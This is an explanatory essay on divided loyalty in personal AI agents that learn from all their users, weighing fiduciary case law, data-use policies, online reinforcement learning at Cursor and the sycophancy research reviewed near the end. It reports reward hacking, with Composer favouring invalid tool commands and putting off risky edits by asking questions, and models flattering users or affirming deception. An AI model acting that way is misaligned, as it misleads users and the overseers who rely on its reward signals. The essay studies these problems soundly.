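# Divided loyalty in personal AI agents that learn from every user they serve

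## Whom does a personal AI agent serve, and how does it learn from its users?

A personal AI agent is an AI system that advises one person and acts on that person's behalf. It runs on the same kind of large language model as a chatbot, but instead of only replying with text, it works through a task in several steps, using outside tools and keeping track of what it finds. An agent asked to plan a trip may compare prices, fill in the booking forms and pay with a stored card. *Designing Loyalty* (Genasci Smith, Wu and King, 2026), a Stanford University policy brief, lists Amazon, Google, Anthropic, OpenAI, Perplexity, Meta and Microsoft as companies that have put such agents into browsers and apps since early 2025. An agent may need its user's passwords, bank records, health information and correspondence to do its work well.

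The company behind the agent usually also uses records of people's interactions with its agents to improve the model those agents share, and such records are among the best means of doing so. Both the user and the company want her task done well, but the company also wants the next version to be better for everybody. These aims are usually compatible, but they can conflict when the learning leaves the user worse off or helps someone she is bargaining with.

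### Ana's rent

Suppose Ana rents a flat for $1,800 a month. Her lease runs out in eight weeks, and her landlord wants $1,980 a month to renew it. She asks her agent to negotiate and tells it two things she would never tell the landlord: she would pay up to $1,900, and she badly wants to stay because her son's school is around the corner. The agent reads the landlord's emails, looks up what similar flats rent for and drafts a counteroffer of $1,840. Ana approves it and the agent sends it.

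Four parties matter here. Ana is the user. The provider is the company that trains or runs the agent and decides what it learns from. In practice, one company may train the model and another may build a product on it, and Genasci Smith and colleagues would hold both responsible. The model is the trained software, a very large set of numerical weights that determine how the agent responds. The fourth party is the provider's other users, who include many tenants and some landlords, possibly Ana's own.

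The model is a party only in a limited sense, since it has nothing to gain from the rent. In *AI loyalty*, an early argument that assistants should be loyal to their users, Aguirre, Dempsey and colleagues (2020) even thought that an AI system could be more loyal than a human professional, because it presumably has no salary or pride to protect. That may be so, but its loyalty then depends entirely on the people who decide what the model is trained to do.

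### Where Ana's data can go

Personalisation means storing or using Ana's data only to serve Ana. Aggregate learning means using data from many users to change a shared model or product. Data from Ana's negotiation can contribute to either in several ways.

Memory is the most personal way for the agent to learn, since only Ana benefits, starting with her next request. The agent notes that she cares about the school and dislikes confrontation, and it uses those notes again next year. Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization* gives OpenAI's figures showing that its chatbot's factual recall rose from 67.9% in 2025 to 82.8% in 2026, and its adherence to users' preferences from 55.3% to 71.3%. Ana can also undo this learning, though she has to know where to look. OpenAI stores saved memories apart from the chats they came from, so deleting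 the conversation can leave the memory in place. Google's Gemini assistant can also draw directly on past chats, and deleting one of those chats stops the assistant from using it to personalise later answers.

Personalisation can go further than keeping notes on a user. *Deep Personalization* (2026) describes Coco, an assistant that runs on the user's own machine, observes her work and offers help unasked. The system scores an offer 1 if she accepts it and 0 if she rejects it. With those scores alone, the assistant could drift towards silence, since it would then never be rejected. Coco's designers therefore also look at what the user does after the assistant has stayed quiet, and score the silence as a mistake if she turns out to have needed help. This training changes only her assistant, not any other user's. Personalisation differs from aggregate learning in whose later service the data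 affects, and it matters little whether the system writes a note or adjusts its weights.

Calling data "memory" does not guarantee that it stays on the personal side, either. OpenAI's help page *Your Year with ChatGPT* tells users that the company may train on their chats and saved memories if the setting "Improve the model for everyone" is on. With that setting on, a note about the school could be used both to help Ana and to train the shared model.

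According to Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* and the answers published with it, human reviewers read a subset of chats, judge whether the replies were poor, inaccurate or harmful, and suggest better ones. When the assistant operates Android apps for a user, it takes screenshots, which trained reviewers also look at if the user's activity setting is on. A reviewer might read Ana's counteroffer, decide that it conceded too much too early, and write a firmer one. The firmer letter would come too late for Ana, who sent hers long before, but it would help people who negotiate after the provider next trains the model. Google disconnects chats from the user's account before passing them to outside reviewers. This protects Ana's identity, but it also means that deleting her activity does not delete the reviewed copy, which Google keeps for up to three years.

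In supervised training, engineers give the model examples of good replies and adjust its weights to make similar replies more likely. The examples can come from reviewers or from users' conversations. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* says that ChatGPT improves by further training on people's conversations, unless they opt out. Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) describes the benefit as better models for all users. Ana is one of those users, but her share of the benefit is tiny and arrives only with a later model.

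Supervised training also makes the effect of a conversation hard to undo. Anthropic leaves deleted conversations out of future training, and OpenAI's opt-out covers new conversations. Neither changes a model that has already trained on the data, a limit that Terms.Law, a legal information site, states explicitly for deletion. Training spreads the effect of each conversation over weights that a vast number of other conversations also shaped, so the model has no separate entry for Ana that the provider could erase. The provider could train a new model without her data, but no provider would pay for that to remove one rent negotiation.

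Ana teaches the system even when she gives no explicit feedback. She can send a draft unchanged, rewrite it or throw it away, and the provider can turn each of these choices into a reward, a numerical score for the agent's action. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the model's weights so that actions with high rewards become more frequent. Explicit ratings work the same way, but they can share more than the user expects. If she clicks thumbs up or thumbs down, OpenAI may train on the entire conversation, even if she has opted out of training. A thumbs up for a well-written letter could therefore add the $1,900 limit to the training data. The benefit goes to everyone who uses the shared model, and it can arrive within hours. Ana cannot undo the effect of her click once the weights have changed, though the provider can return to an earlier version of the model.

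A reward based on Ana's approval may not measure how well the agent served her. She approves the letter because it reads well, but she only finds out weeks later whether the rent came down, and nobody ever finds out what a tougher letter would have got her.

In live comparison, by contrast, the provider learns through the service itself. In an A/B test, it gives one version of its product to some users and another version to the rest, then compares the results. If Ana's agent is running a more conciliatory version, her landlord gets a softer letter. She benefits immediately if that version is better and loses if it is worse, while later users get the better version either way. The provider can withdraw the worse version the same afternoon, but Ana's landlord will already have the letter. Deleting her records afterwards would not remove what the provider learned from them, because it has already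 used that to choose a version.

### A loop that closes in hours

Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, has published an unusually detailed account of how its agent learns quickly from users. The agent helps programmers write code rather than negotiate leases, but it still acts on their behalf, and the same learning mechanism would work in a personal agent.

The first product to learn this way was Tab, which predicts a programmer's next edit and shows it as a suggestion to accept or ignore. In September 2025 it was handling over 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the training with a simplified rule. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the average reward for showing the suggestion is

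0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25,

which is positive exactly when p is above 25%. A model that maximises this reward will speak up when it has at least a one-in-four chance of being useful and otherwise stay quiet. The real rule is more complicated, since it also takes account of the length of a suggestion and of possible jumps to other places in the code.

The method needs reactions to the current version of the model, so after every update Cursor has to release the new version and collect new reactions before it can take the next step. Most providers release a new model every few months, while Cursor was releasing one and collecting the data for the next step within 1.5 to 2 hours. Users are therefore part of the training process in a way that people whose old chats are in a dataset are not.

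The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted its suggestions at a 28% higher rate. This is decent evidence that learning from users in aggregate can serve the individual user. The product became less annoying, and the people who supplied the data got the improvement, often on the same day.

By March 2026 Cursor was training Composer, a model that carries out whole coding tasks, on its users' responses. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, explains the choice by arguing that a computer is much easier to simulate than the person using it, so the surest way to prepare a model for real users is to train it on its interactions with them. In each cycle, which takes about five hours, Cursor collects billions of tokens (word fragments) from interactions with the current version, converts users' responses into rewards,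 updates the weights, tests the result for regressions and ships it. In A/B tests, the agent's edits survived in users' code 2.28% more often, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and the delay before a response fell by 10.3%.

The same engineers describe two flaws in the reward. At first, they discarded examples in which the model issued an invalid command to one of its tools. Invalid commands therefore went unpenalised, and training favoured them on tasks the model was likely to fail. The engineers fixed this by counting such commands as failures. Later, Composer began to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it was not penalised for code it had not written. The rate of editing would have dropped steeply if the team had not noticed this in their monitoring and changed the reward.

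Jackson and colleagues find this hopeful because real users are harder to fool than a benchmark, and if the reward captures what users want, a higher reward means a better model by definition. This seems close to right for programmers, who mostly want the same thing, code that works, and whose feedback typically reaches Composer within an hour. In a rent negotiation, feedback takes longer and users want conflicting things, since the tenant wants a lower rent and the landlord a higher one. A model that serves both can win approval from both, and the total approval won't show whether either of them did well.

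Cursor's more recent history shows that data from one kind of work can help train a model for others. In July 2026, Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5* announced a general model trained jointly with SpaceXAI on data that included trillions of tokens from Cursor, among them users' interactions with code and tools. The model is meant for finance and legal work as well as programming, so a programmer's corrections may now help people who don't program. SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor in August. In its *Data Use & Privacy Overview*, Cursor promises not to train on customers' data when they switch on "Privacy Mode", and the promise was still in the version that ConductAtlas' *Cursor Data Use Privacy Overview* captured on 9 September 2026, after the sale. With the mode off, Cursor may store and train on prompts, code and editor actions.

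Fast loops will probably spread beyond code editors. *OpenClaw-RL* (2026) presents a system that trains personal agents on whatever follows each of their actions, such as a correction or a question the user has to repeat, so that the agents improve through use. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026) go further in *Position*, arguing that a deployed system should never stop learning if it receives rewards and cannot be optimal as it stands. Such a loop is personalisation if a user's corrections train only her own copy of the model, and aggregate learning if everyone's corrections train a shared model. The provider chooses between the two, and the engineering is much the same for both.

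### Loyalty and two conflicts

Loyalty means acting for the person you serve without putting your own or anyone else's interests first. A conflict of interest exists when another interest could distort the judgement you owe that person, whether or not it does. An agent that gets Ana an excellent rent may therefore still have had a conflict of interest. Aguirre and colleagues use both ideas to define an AI system as loyal to the degree that its design minimises conflicts of interest and makes them visible, and that it gives priority to the user's interests.

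An agent can be loyal in this sense and still consider other people. The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagined a user who is due to see a visiting secretary-general at the same time as his anniversary dinner, and an assistant that solves the problem by delaying the visitor's plane. Aguirre and colleagues discuss this example and argue that a loyal assistant should reflect the user's own values and manners, with some hard ethical limits. Ana wants a lower rent, but she presumably doesn't want her agent to forge a competing offer.

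The duty of loyalty has to rest on people and companies. Software has no legal personhood and no assets to pay a judgment with, so a duty placed on the agent itself would be unenforceable. Genasci Smith and colleagues want the developers and deployers of agents to owe a duty similar to that of doctors and lawyers, who are fiduciaries. The law requires fiduciaries to use their power over someone's interests for that person's benefit.

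One conflict is between the provider and the user. Their example is Amazon's "Buy for Me", an agent that lets a shopper buy products from other companies' websites without leaving the Amazon app. The agent gives her more choice, but it also gives Amazon a reason to keep her in the app and to capture data on her purchases from its competitors. Ana's provider has a similar conflict even if it sells nothing, because it would learn more from trying an unproven negotiating style on her than from using the one it already trusts.

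The other conflict is between users, and it would remain even if the provider had no commercial interests. Genasci Smith and colleagues compare it to that of a lawyer, who breaches the duty of loyalty by using what she learned from one client to benefit another, even if the first client suffers no harm. Suppose the shared model learns, from thousands of negotiations like Ana's, that tenants with a child in a nearby school usually give in at the second refusal. Even though nobody has leaked Ana's name or her $1,900 limit, a landlord whose agent runs on that model bargains better against the next tenant like her, and perhaps against Ana herself next year.

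Pooling information across users can also benefit them. Aguirre and colleagues note that spam filters beat spammers by sharing information about what people mark as spam, and they expect loyal assistants to help people with common interests coordinate in a similar way. Tenants who pooled what they knew about landlords' tactics would probably all pay a little less rent. Spam is an easy case, though, because no recipient loses when another's filter improves, whereas two tenants may want the same flat.

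## Does a duty of loyalty to one user rule out learning from all of them?

Courts have spent three hundred years working out what trustees, lawyers and company directors owe the people they act for. These duties don't automatically bind Ana's provider. Genasci Smith and colleagues doubt that judges would extend them to AI agents on their own, because under agency law the person served is supposed to control directly what the agent does. They therefore want legislation. Fiduciary law is still the best guide to what a provider would take on by promising loyalty, and its rules on using information are stricter than most people would guess.

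In the UK Supreme Court's *Rukhadze v Recovery Partners GP Ltd* (2025), Lord Briggs starts from the fiduciary's undertaking of "single-minded loyalty" and explains two rules that protect it. The conflict rule forbids a fiduciary to put herself in a position where her own interest may conflict with her duty. A trustee who buys the trust's house for herself breaks this rule even if she pays a fair price, because she is on both sides of the sale. The profit rule requires a fiduciary to hand over any profit she makes from her position, unless the person she serves has given fully informed consent to her keeping it.

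She can break both rules without being dishonest or costing anyone money. Lord Briggs traces the reason to *Keech v Sandford*, a 1726 case in which a trustee held the lease of a market for a child. The landlord refused to renew the lease for the child, so the trustee took it for himself. The judge found no fraud but made him give up the profits. He reasoned that if trustees could keep leases that landlords would not renew for the beneficiary, very few leases would be renewed for beneficiaries. The rule is meant to remove a temptation, so it has to apply to honest trustees too.

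### Boardman v Phipps

The best-known example of this strictness is *Boardman v Phipps*, a case about a solicitor who made money for everyone involved. Tom Boardman advised a family trust that owned 8,000 of the 30,000 shares in Lester & Harris, a struggling textile company. In December 1956 he and Tom Phipps, one of the trust's beneficiaries, attended the company's annual meeting on the trust's behalf and concluded that somebody friendly had to take control, which the trust itself could not do. Drawing on the printed case papers, Hicks explains in *Proprietary relief in Boardman v Phipps* that the trust's terms did not allow it to buy more shares, that it had no money to buy them, and that a court would probably have refused to lift the restriction.

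The two men therefore bought the shares with their own money and at their own risk. They told the trustees, one of whom, an accountant called Fox, later testified that he was "only too glad", as Viscount Dilhorne recounts in the House of Lords judgment *Phipps v Boardman* (1966). Boardman negotiated for almost two years, and because the company's chairman thought he was acting for the trust, he obtained its detailed trading accounts and information about its factories. He and Phipps eventually bought more than 18,000 shares, most of them at £4 10s each. Boardman became chairman, sold off the unprofitable parts and paid out the proceeds. The trust received £47,000 and the two men made £75,000.

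Then Tom's brother John, who was entitled to five-eighteenths of the estate, sued for the same fraction of their profit. He won in every court, though only by three votes to two in the House of Lords. His share of the £75,000 was about £20,800, before a generous deduction that the courts allowed for the two men's work. The majority accepted that the two men had acted honestly, but held them liable because they had made the profit with information and an opportunity that came to them while they represented the trust, and did not have the informed consent of all its beneficiaries.

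Ana's provider is in a fairly similar position to Boardman's. It obtains information while acting for her, uses it to build something it can sell, and may well leave her better off. It could also argue that it has taken nothing Ana could have used, since she has no way of training a model on her own emails, but Boardman could say the same of the shares and was still held liable.

The judges disagreed about why the information mattered. Two of the majority thought that confidential information could be trust property. Lord Cohen did not, but held the men liable because of how they had obtained it. Lord Upjohn, dissenting, thought that no reasonable person would have seen a real possibility of conflict, because the trust was never going to buy the shares. His view would appeal to anyone who wants to train on harmless data.

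In *Rukhadze*, the Supreme Court declined to soften the rule. Three men had left the businesses they worked for and taken over a job recovering assets for the family of a wealthy Georgian who had died. The trial judge put their profit at $179 million, allowed them a quarter of it for their work and skill, and ordered them to pay the remaining $134 million. They argued that a fiduciary should be able to keep a profit he would have made anyway, without any breach. All seven justices dismissed the appeal, and the majority refused to consider what would have happened without the breach. A fiduciary who never asked for consent also cannot argue that he would have got it. A provider under this rule could not defend a silent default by showing that most users would have said yes.

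Under Lord Briggs's test, a court asks whether the profit owed its existence "to a significant extent" to property, information or some other advantage that came with the role. He gives the example of a company director who bets on horses. If the company makes cars, the winnings are his own. If it runs a racing stable and he uses what he learned at work to bet, they belong to the company unless it has agreed otherwise. A provider that trains on public web pages is like the car company's director, while one that trains on Ana's negotiation is more like the racing stable's.

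The word "significant" makes the analogy hard to apply. Ana's negotiation adds next to nothing to the value of a model trained on millions of conversations, though all the conversations together may add a great deal. If a court counted users one at a time, no one's data would ever be significant, but if it counted them together, the provider might owe a large sum made up of claims worth a fraction of a cent each. Lord Leggatt's narrower version of the rule, which the UK Supreme Court sets out in its summary of the case, would raise another difficulty. In his view, a fiduciary must not exploit property, information or opportunities *belonging to* the person she serves, and she owes only the profit that the breach caused. Ana's $1,900 limit seems to belong to her, but it is much less clear who owns the counteroffer, which the provider's model wrote and Ana only approved.

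### Sole interest or best interest

*Boardman* applies what trust lawyers call the sole interest rule. As Langbein (2005) explains in *Questioning the Trust Law Duty of Loyalty*, this rule requires a trustee to administer the trust solely for the beneficiaries. Any transaction in which she has even a potential interest of her own is a breach, however much it benefits them. The alternative is a best interest rule, which allows a fiduciary to gain from an act that best serves the person she acts for.

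American law already uses the looser rule in places. Under the Uniform Power of Attorney Act, a model statute on authorising someone else to manage one's affairs, an agent who acts with care, competence and diligence for the principal's best interest is not liable merely because she also benefits. A commentator who quotes this rule on JD Supra thinks it waters down the fiduciary principle. But Ana's agent is much more like a person with a power of attorney, who pays bills and signs papers on someone's instructions, than like a trustee.

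Suppose the agent sends the best letter it can write and the provider records what happens. If the recording is part of serving Ana, the looser best interest rule allows it, and the provider may benefit as a by-product. But if training on the record is a separate act, it needs its own justification, and showing that it did Ana no harm does not show that it was best for her. Most training on a single user's data is probably neutral for that user. It would fail the sole interest rule without consent, and it would not clearly pass the best interest rule either.

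Genasci Smith and colleagues propose something close to a sole interest rule. Developers and deployers could use data from an agent's work only to carry out the user's instructions, and would need informed consent for any other use, including model training. The duty applies only when an agent acts within the authority delegated to it, but it covers every later use of any data acquired through that delegation.

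*Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence* (Benthall and Shekman, 2023) points out that the European Union's Data Governance Act already restricts data intermediaries, companies that help people control their data. They may use the data they collect only to provide that service. But an intermediary can do its job without learning much from its customers, whereas AI agents have improved largely by learning from theirs.

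*Who Does Your AI Work For?* (Erickson, 2026) proposes a milder limit for conversational agents. They should not share, sell or otherwise exploit a user's information in ways that harm her, and should not pass it to third parties without her permission except in extraordinary circumstances. Under that standard, the provider could train on Ana's counteroffer as long as doing so didn't harm her. But she would have to find out whether it had, and the harm might be hard to notice, such as a landlord who bargains slightly harder next spring.

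That difficulty is the best argument for a strict rule. Galoob and Leib, in *Fiduciary Loyalty, Inside and Out*, argue that loyalty depends partly on how a fiduciary deliberates and how her deliberation connects to her actions. Outsiders can rarely observe this, so it makes sense to forbid the conflicted position instead of trying to prove a bad motive. The argument may be a little weaker for AI providers than for trustees, because part of a provider's deliberation is written down as a reward function, which an auditor could read. But people with a business to run still choose that reward function, and they face a temptation similar to that of the trustee in Keech.

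The Stanford proposal's consent rule is also in tension with its case against disclosure. Genasci Smith and colleagues argue that disclosure doesn't resolve conflicts of interest because consumers lack the time, attention and skill to evaluate it, and often have no good alternative. Informed consent to model training makes the same demands on them. The rule changes little if the standard for consent is low, but a high standard may leave providers without most of the data.

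### One client, or one beneficiary among many

A trustee often serves several people who want different things. The Phipps trust paid an annuity to the widow and left the rest to the children, so safe investments would have suited her and riskier ones might have suited them. The law requires trustees to be impartial in such cases. Benthall and Shekman explain that an impartial trustee need not treat beneficiaries equally. She may strike a balance that favours one of them, as long as neither favouritism nor her own interest influenced it. Company directors have similar latitude when they balance the interests of different classes of shareholder.

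Providers have an appealing defence of learning from every user. If a provider is a kind of trustee for all its users, the shared model is their common fund, and learning from everyone is good management of that fund. The provider can be impartial even if some users gain more than others.

The defence works better for some of the provider's activities than for others. When engineers decide whether the next model should get better at tenancy letters or at tax returns, they are dividing a common resource, and nobody could expect them to put Ana first. But when the agent writes to her landlord, it acts for her alone. If it tried to be impartial between landlord and tenant, it would be a mediator, which isn't what Ana asked for. Benthall and Shekman advise anyone balancing several people's interests to be guided by the purpose the relationship was set up for, which in Ana's case was to lower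 her rent.

So a provider can use impartiality to decide how to share out the benefits of a model, but that doesn't show it was entitled to put Ana's negotiation into the common fund. The beneficiaries of a family trust share a fund because someone gave it to them jointly. Ana and her landlord received no such gift, and are connected only by a flat and perhaps by using the same software supplier.

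Even where sharing is legitimate, combining many people's interests into one objective is hard. Benthall and Shekman draw on the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which covers voting rules that pick a single winner from people's rankings of the options. Under any such rule, either one voter can dictate the result, or only two outcomes are possible, or someone can sometimes do better by misreporting her ranking. A provider that infers what users want from their clicks and corrections faces a version of the third problem, because users who learn how the system responds have a reason to exaggerate.

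Benthall and Shekman's remedy is to keep the step that finds out what users want separate from the step that combines the answers. For the same reason, they advise against online reward learning, in which a system keeps revising its picture of what people want while it operates. They also worry that the system could manipulate this process. Cursor's fast loop differs somewhat because its engineers set the reward, but Composer's habit of putting off risky edits is much like the problems that concerned Benthall and Shekman.

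Another option is to accept only changes to a model that make some users better off and none worse off. There may be plenty of these for programmers, but there are hardly any for landlords and tenants arguing over $80 a month, except changes that save both sides time.

### What a loyal provider may train on

Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, focuses on the signals that providers optimise rather than on data in general. He thinks developers of long-term assistants already owe users something like a fiduciary duty, whatever their contracts say. The duty comes from an undertaking the developer makes through design. It builds a system that seems attentive and concerned for the user's interests, invites her to rely on it, and keeps control of how it behaves. A general-purpose assistant that someone has used for months, with custom instructions and a store of personal context,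 is enough to create the duty. Lange is making a moral argument about how companies should organise themselves, not predicting what a court would order.

Lange distinguishes three kinds of signal. Signals of user benefit create no conflict, because optimising for benefit is what loyalty requires. Satisfaction is an imperfect proxy for benefit, so relying on it is at first a question of competence. It becomes disloyal when a developer knows the proxy is misleading but doesn't correct it because doing so would reduce engagement. Signals of engagement tied to retention or revenue do create a conflict, because they make the developer's own interest part of what the agent is optimised for. In Ana's case, the rent she ends up paying would be a signal of benefit, her thumbs up a signal of satisfaction, and her subscription renewal a signal of engagement.

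For conflicts, Lange borrows an order of remedies from fiduciary doctrine. A developer must eliminate a conflict if it can. If it can't, it must neutralise the conflict so that the other interest does not shape its judgement. If that fails too, it must stop the conflicted activity. He suggests four ways of neutralising:

- separating the teams responsible for engagement from those who design what affects users
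- having independent reviewers check training and evaluation against users' interests
- keeping records of the basis for each decision
- making identifiable people answerable for it

Lange is not confident that this will be enough. A regulator can remove a financial adviser's commission without stopping her from giving advice. But a commercial assistant's model may be optimised for engagement, and current methods struggle to separate that objective from the advice it gives. Under Lange's last resort, a developer that could not neutralise the conflict would have to stop optimising for retention, but it could still learn from users in aggregate by training on evidence that the assistant had helped them.

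The classification sorts signals by what they measure and leaves open whom the resulting model will help. Evidence of which arguments lowered Ana's rent is a clear signal of user benefit, but it would help landlords' agents too. Lange leaves for later work the conflicts between users whose interests a developer cannot serve at once. He therefore addresses the conflict between Ana and her provider but says little about the one between Ana and other users.

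The duty of care in Lange's account requires learning from everyone, because a fiduciary must find out what she needs to know to act competently. Some harms, such as growing dependence on a companion or a slow loss of contact with reality, build up over months, and a user reading one exchange at a time may never notice them. The developer can see them in data from many users, so Lange would hold it in breach of that duty if it could have looked and didn't. He also concedes that watching users closely enough to protect them gives the developer more power over them.

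This is hard to reconcile with the Stanford proposal. Monitoring thousands of conversations for signs of dependence is not part of carrying out any one user's instructions, so a strict reading would require consent from each user, and the people most at risk might refuse. The sensible answer is probably to waive consent for monitoring that protects the users being monitored and prohibit using the same data to make the product more attractive, though the two uses would be hard to keep separate.

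Aguirre and colleagues expect conflicts whenever the provider's revenue depends on *how* an assistant operates, for instance on which hotel it books. They suggest the conflict disappears if revenue depends only on people using the assistant, as with a subscription or an assistant bundled with a phone. They also want the assistant's goals to be open to inspection by users or auditors, and preferably adjustable.

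Charging a subscription would remove the company's reason to steer Ana towards a particular landlord or bank. Lange's conflict would remain, because the company would depend on keeping its subscribers. The company would also still want to learn from users' data, because a better model would sell more subscriptions.

Benthall and Shekman go furthest in making loyalty an engineering requirement. A designer should first establish the context in which the system will work, then who its principals are (the people it must serve), then what their best interests are and how to combine them. Only after that should the designer test the system for loyalty and for care. Identifying the principals matters because they may not be the people who operate the system. In a hospital, patients may be the principals and staff only users, so the system can obey staff but must look after patients. A provider that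 had to write down whether Ana was a principal, a source of training data or both would at least have to notice that the roles differ.

Benthall and Shekman also prefer loyalty to a user's best interests over obedience, because no user can spell out everything a complex system should do. Their example is an email service that keeps deleted messages for a while in case the user pressed the wrong button. The example is sensible, but a provider with discretion to decide what is good for Ana could decide that better models are good for her, and that its own training programme is therefore loyal to her. They guard against this with what other scholars call a "loyalty two-step", a general duty to avoid conflicts backed by specific rules, such as collecting and storing data only when a legitimate purpose requires it.

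### Can a company be loyal to users and shareholders?

All these proposals grew out of a wider debate about internet platforms. In 2016 the legal scholar Jack Balkin argued that companies holding large amounts of personal data should count as "information fiduciaries". Like doctors and lawyers, these companies know a great deal about people who know little about them and cannot check what they do, so he argued that they should owe those people duties.

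Lina Khan and David Pozen published the best-known reply in 2019. They argued that the directors of most large American technology companies already owe a fiduciary duty to shareholders, and cannot be loyal to both shareholders and users if the company makes its money by exploiting users' data and attention. They also doubted that anyone could enforce a duty of loyalty to so many users, and feared that a respectable-sounding "fiduciary" duty would replace stronger measures, such as changing how the companies make money.

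The law seems able to resolve the conflict between a company's duties to its users and to its shareholders. Benthall and Shekman argue that directors must pursue shareholders' interests within the law, so a statutory right to loyalty for users would be one more legal constraint. Breaking it would hurt shareholders through fines and lost goodwill. Genasci Smith and colleagues add that companies in health care and finance already owe duties to patients and clients that sometimes override those to shareholders, yet hospitals and banks can still operate.

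On Benthall and Shekman's reasoning, a director has a reason to respect users only as far as disloyalty is likely to cost the company more than it brings in. Genasci Smith and colleagues themselves observe that users would not see breaches and that individual damages would usually be small. Small damages that are rarely awarded will not deter anyone. The remedy in *Boardman* is therefore more useful than it first appears, because it takes the fiduciary's gain regardless of the size of the victim's loss. Ana may have lost nothing measurable, but a provider that had to give up what it earned from millions of users' data would take notice.

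Other advocates have adjusted the proposal. Lange limits it to assistants that people rely on over time, focuses on how companies organise their decisions, and presents it as a supplement to regulation and competition policy. Erickson bases the duty on the way conversational agents present themselves as advisers, rather than on the power that information gives, as Balkin did. Aguirre and colleagues agree with the critics on the main point and say that a loyal assistant needs a different business model.

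Khan and Pozen's objection is strongest against advertising, where a company sells users' attention to somebody else. It is weaker against aggregate learning, which at least produces a better assistant for the people who supplied the data. The most natural defence of learning from everyone starts from that difference.

### Does each user owe something to the others?

The defence of learning from every user is reciprocity, since each user contributes a little and gains much more from what others contribute. Ana's agent negotiates well because it learned from earlier users, and it would be odd for her to benefit from their contributions while refusing to make one.

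A simple model shows how far this goes. Let *N* people use the agent, let each person's data be worth *v* in total to all of them, spread evenly, and let sharing cost each person *c* in risk or lost bargaining power. If everyone shares, each user receives *v* and pays *c*, so the arrangement benefits everyone whenever

*v* > *c*.

But Ana receives the benefit of other people's data whether or not she shares her own. Her own contribution returns only *v*/*N* to her, so sharing serves her interests, taken alone, only when

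*v*/*N* > *c*.

Suppose a million users share their data, each person's data is worth $20 in total, spread evenly across all users, and sharing costs each person five cents. Ana is then $19.95 better off than if nobody shared. But only two thousandths of a cent of her benefit comes from her own data, which costs her five cents to share. An agent loyal only to Ana would therefore advise her to use the model and keep her data to herself.

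That would be free riding, and there is a good case that it is unfair. But Ana would be the one treating other users unfairly, and the provider owes its loyalty to Ana. Her lawyer may believe that she ought to repay a neighbour, and may tell her so, but may not send him the money from her account without her permission. Reciprocity gives Ana a reason to say yes when the provider asks, but it does not entitle the provider to decide for her.

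The two considerations do sometimes agree. When sharing barely burdens the user, as may be the case when a programmer accepts a routine suggestion, a loyal agent has little reason to object. When the learning benefits only the person who supplied it, as with an assistant that learns one user's habits, *N* is in effect 1 and fairness adds nothing. And a user who understands the arrangement may accept it because it is good for her overall. Her consent then authorises the learning, and reciprocity explains why she was sensible to give it.

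A provider could also make sharing worthwhile by giving the better model only to people who contribute. Ana would then be choosing between $19.95 and nothing, and a loyal adviser would tell her to join. But the provider would have created that choice. A lawyer who offered her best advice only to clients who let her reuse their files would be exploiting her position, even if most clients benefited.

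The model also assumes that the benefits spread evenly, which is doubtful when users bargain against each other. If what the agent learns from tenants helps landlords just as much, then every $40 a month that one side gains comes from the other, and *v* for the group may be close to zero. It may even be negative for tenants, whose data would help raise their own rents. Reciprocity only works among users whose interests don't conflict, so a provider that pools everyone's data without checking for conflicts cannot rely on it.

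Reciprocity between users also doesn't settle whether the provider may keep its own gains. Even if Ana and the others all gain from the pool, the company that runs it gains too, from information they gave it for another purpose. The Phipps trust gained £47,000 from Boardman's efforts, but the courts still took his profit, apart from generous pay for his work. A provider has a similar claim to be paid for building and running the model, but it would need its users' consent to keep the rest of its gains.

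## Can training on everyone's feedback make the assistant serve one user worse?

The argument from reciprocity holds only if learning from everyone gives Ana a better assistant. It usually does, but it can make hers worse in two ways. First, feedback measures whether users liked a reply or came back the next day, and people often like replies that do them no good. Second, a single model fitted to everyone's preferences follows the common ones, even when a few users need something quite different.

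### Rewarding flattery

Sycophancy is a language model's tendency to go along with a user's beliefs, even when they are false or unwise. Suppose Ana is sure that the law caps rent increases at 5%, but no such cap applies where she lives. Her agent can correct her or write the confident letter she is hoping for. She would probably give that letter a thumbs up before learning of the mistake from her landlord.

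Providers usually turn such ratings into a reward model, a second model that predicts which replies people will prefer. They then train the assistant to write replies that score highly, which is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) work out when this makes a model more sycophantic. In their idealised version, training multiplies each reply's probability by e^(βr), where r is the reply's score and β is how hard the provider optimises, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1.

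Suppose the model originally agrees with Ana's mistake with probability *p*, and every agreeing reply scores *d* points more than every correction. Writing *k* for e^(βd), the probability of agreement after training is

*pk* / (*pk* + 1 − *p*).

If the model agreed with Ana 30% of the time before training and agreement scores one point more than correction, training with β = 1 raises agreement to 54%, and β = 2 raises it to 76%. If correction scores one point more, training with β = 1 cuts agreement to 14%. A model that was nearly certain Ana was wrong, and agreed only 1% of the time, would still agree less than 3% of the time after training with β = 1. Biased feedback therefore does the most damage where the model was unsure before training.

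Shapira and colleagues tested how often agreement scores higher, using factual questions in which the user pushes a wrong answer. For each question they generated 64 replies that agreed and 64 that corrected the user, and scored all the replies with publicly available reward models. The agreeing replies had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of questions. Optimising for people's preferences, by picking the best-scoring of many replies, made agreement with the wrong answer more common on those questions and less common on the rest.

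People also like flattery in advice about their own lives. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did, even when the users described deception or illegal behaviour. In experiments with 2,405 people, a single conversation with a sycophantic model made participants less willing to take responsibility for a conflict and repair it. The 2025 preprint reports that participants still rated the sycophantic replies as better, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again. A provider relying on either ratings or return visits would therefore have favoured the model that was worse for its users.

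### Outvoting the minority

Flattery can be a problem even when all users want the same thing. Averaging becomes a problem when they don't.

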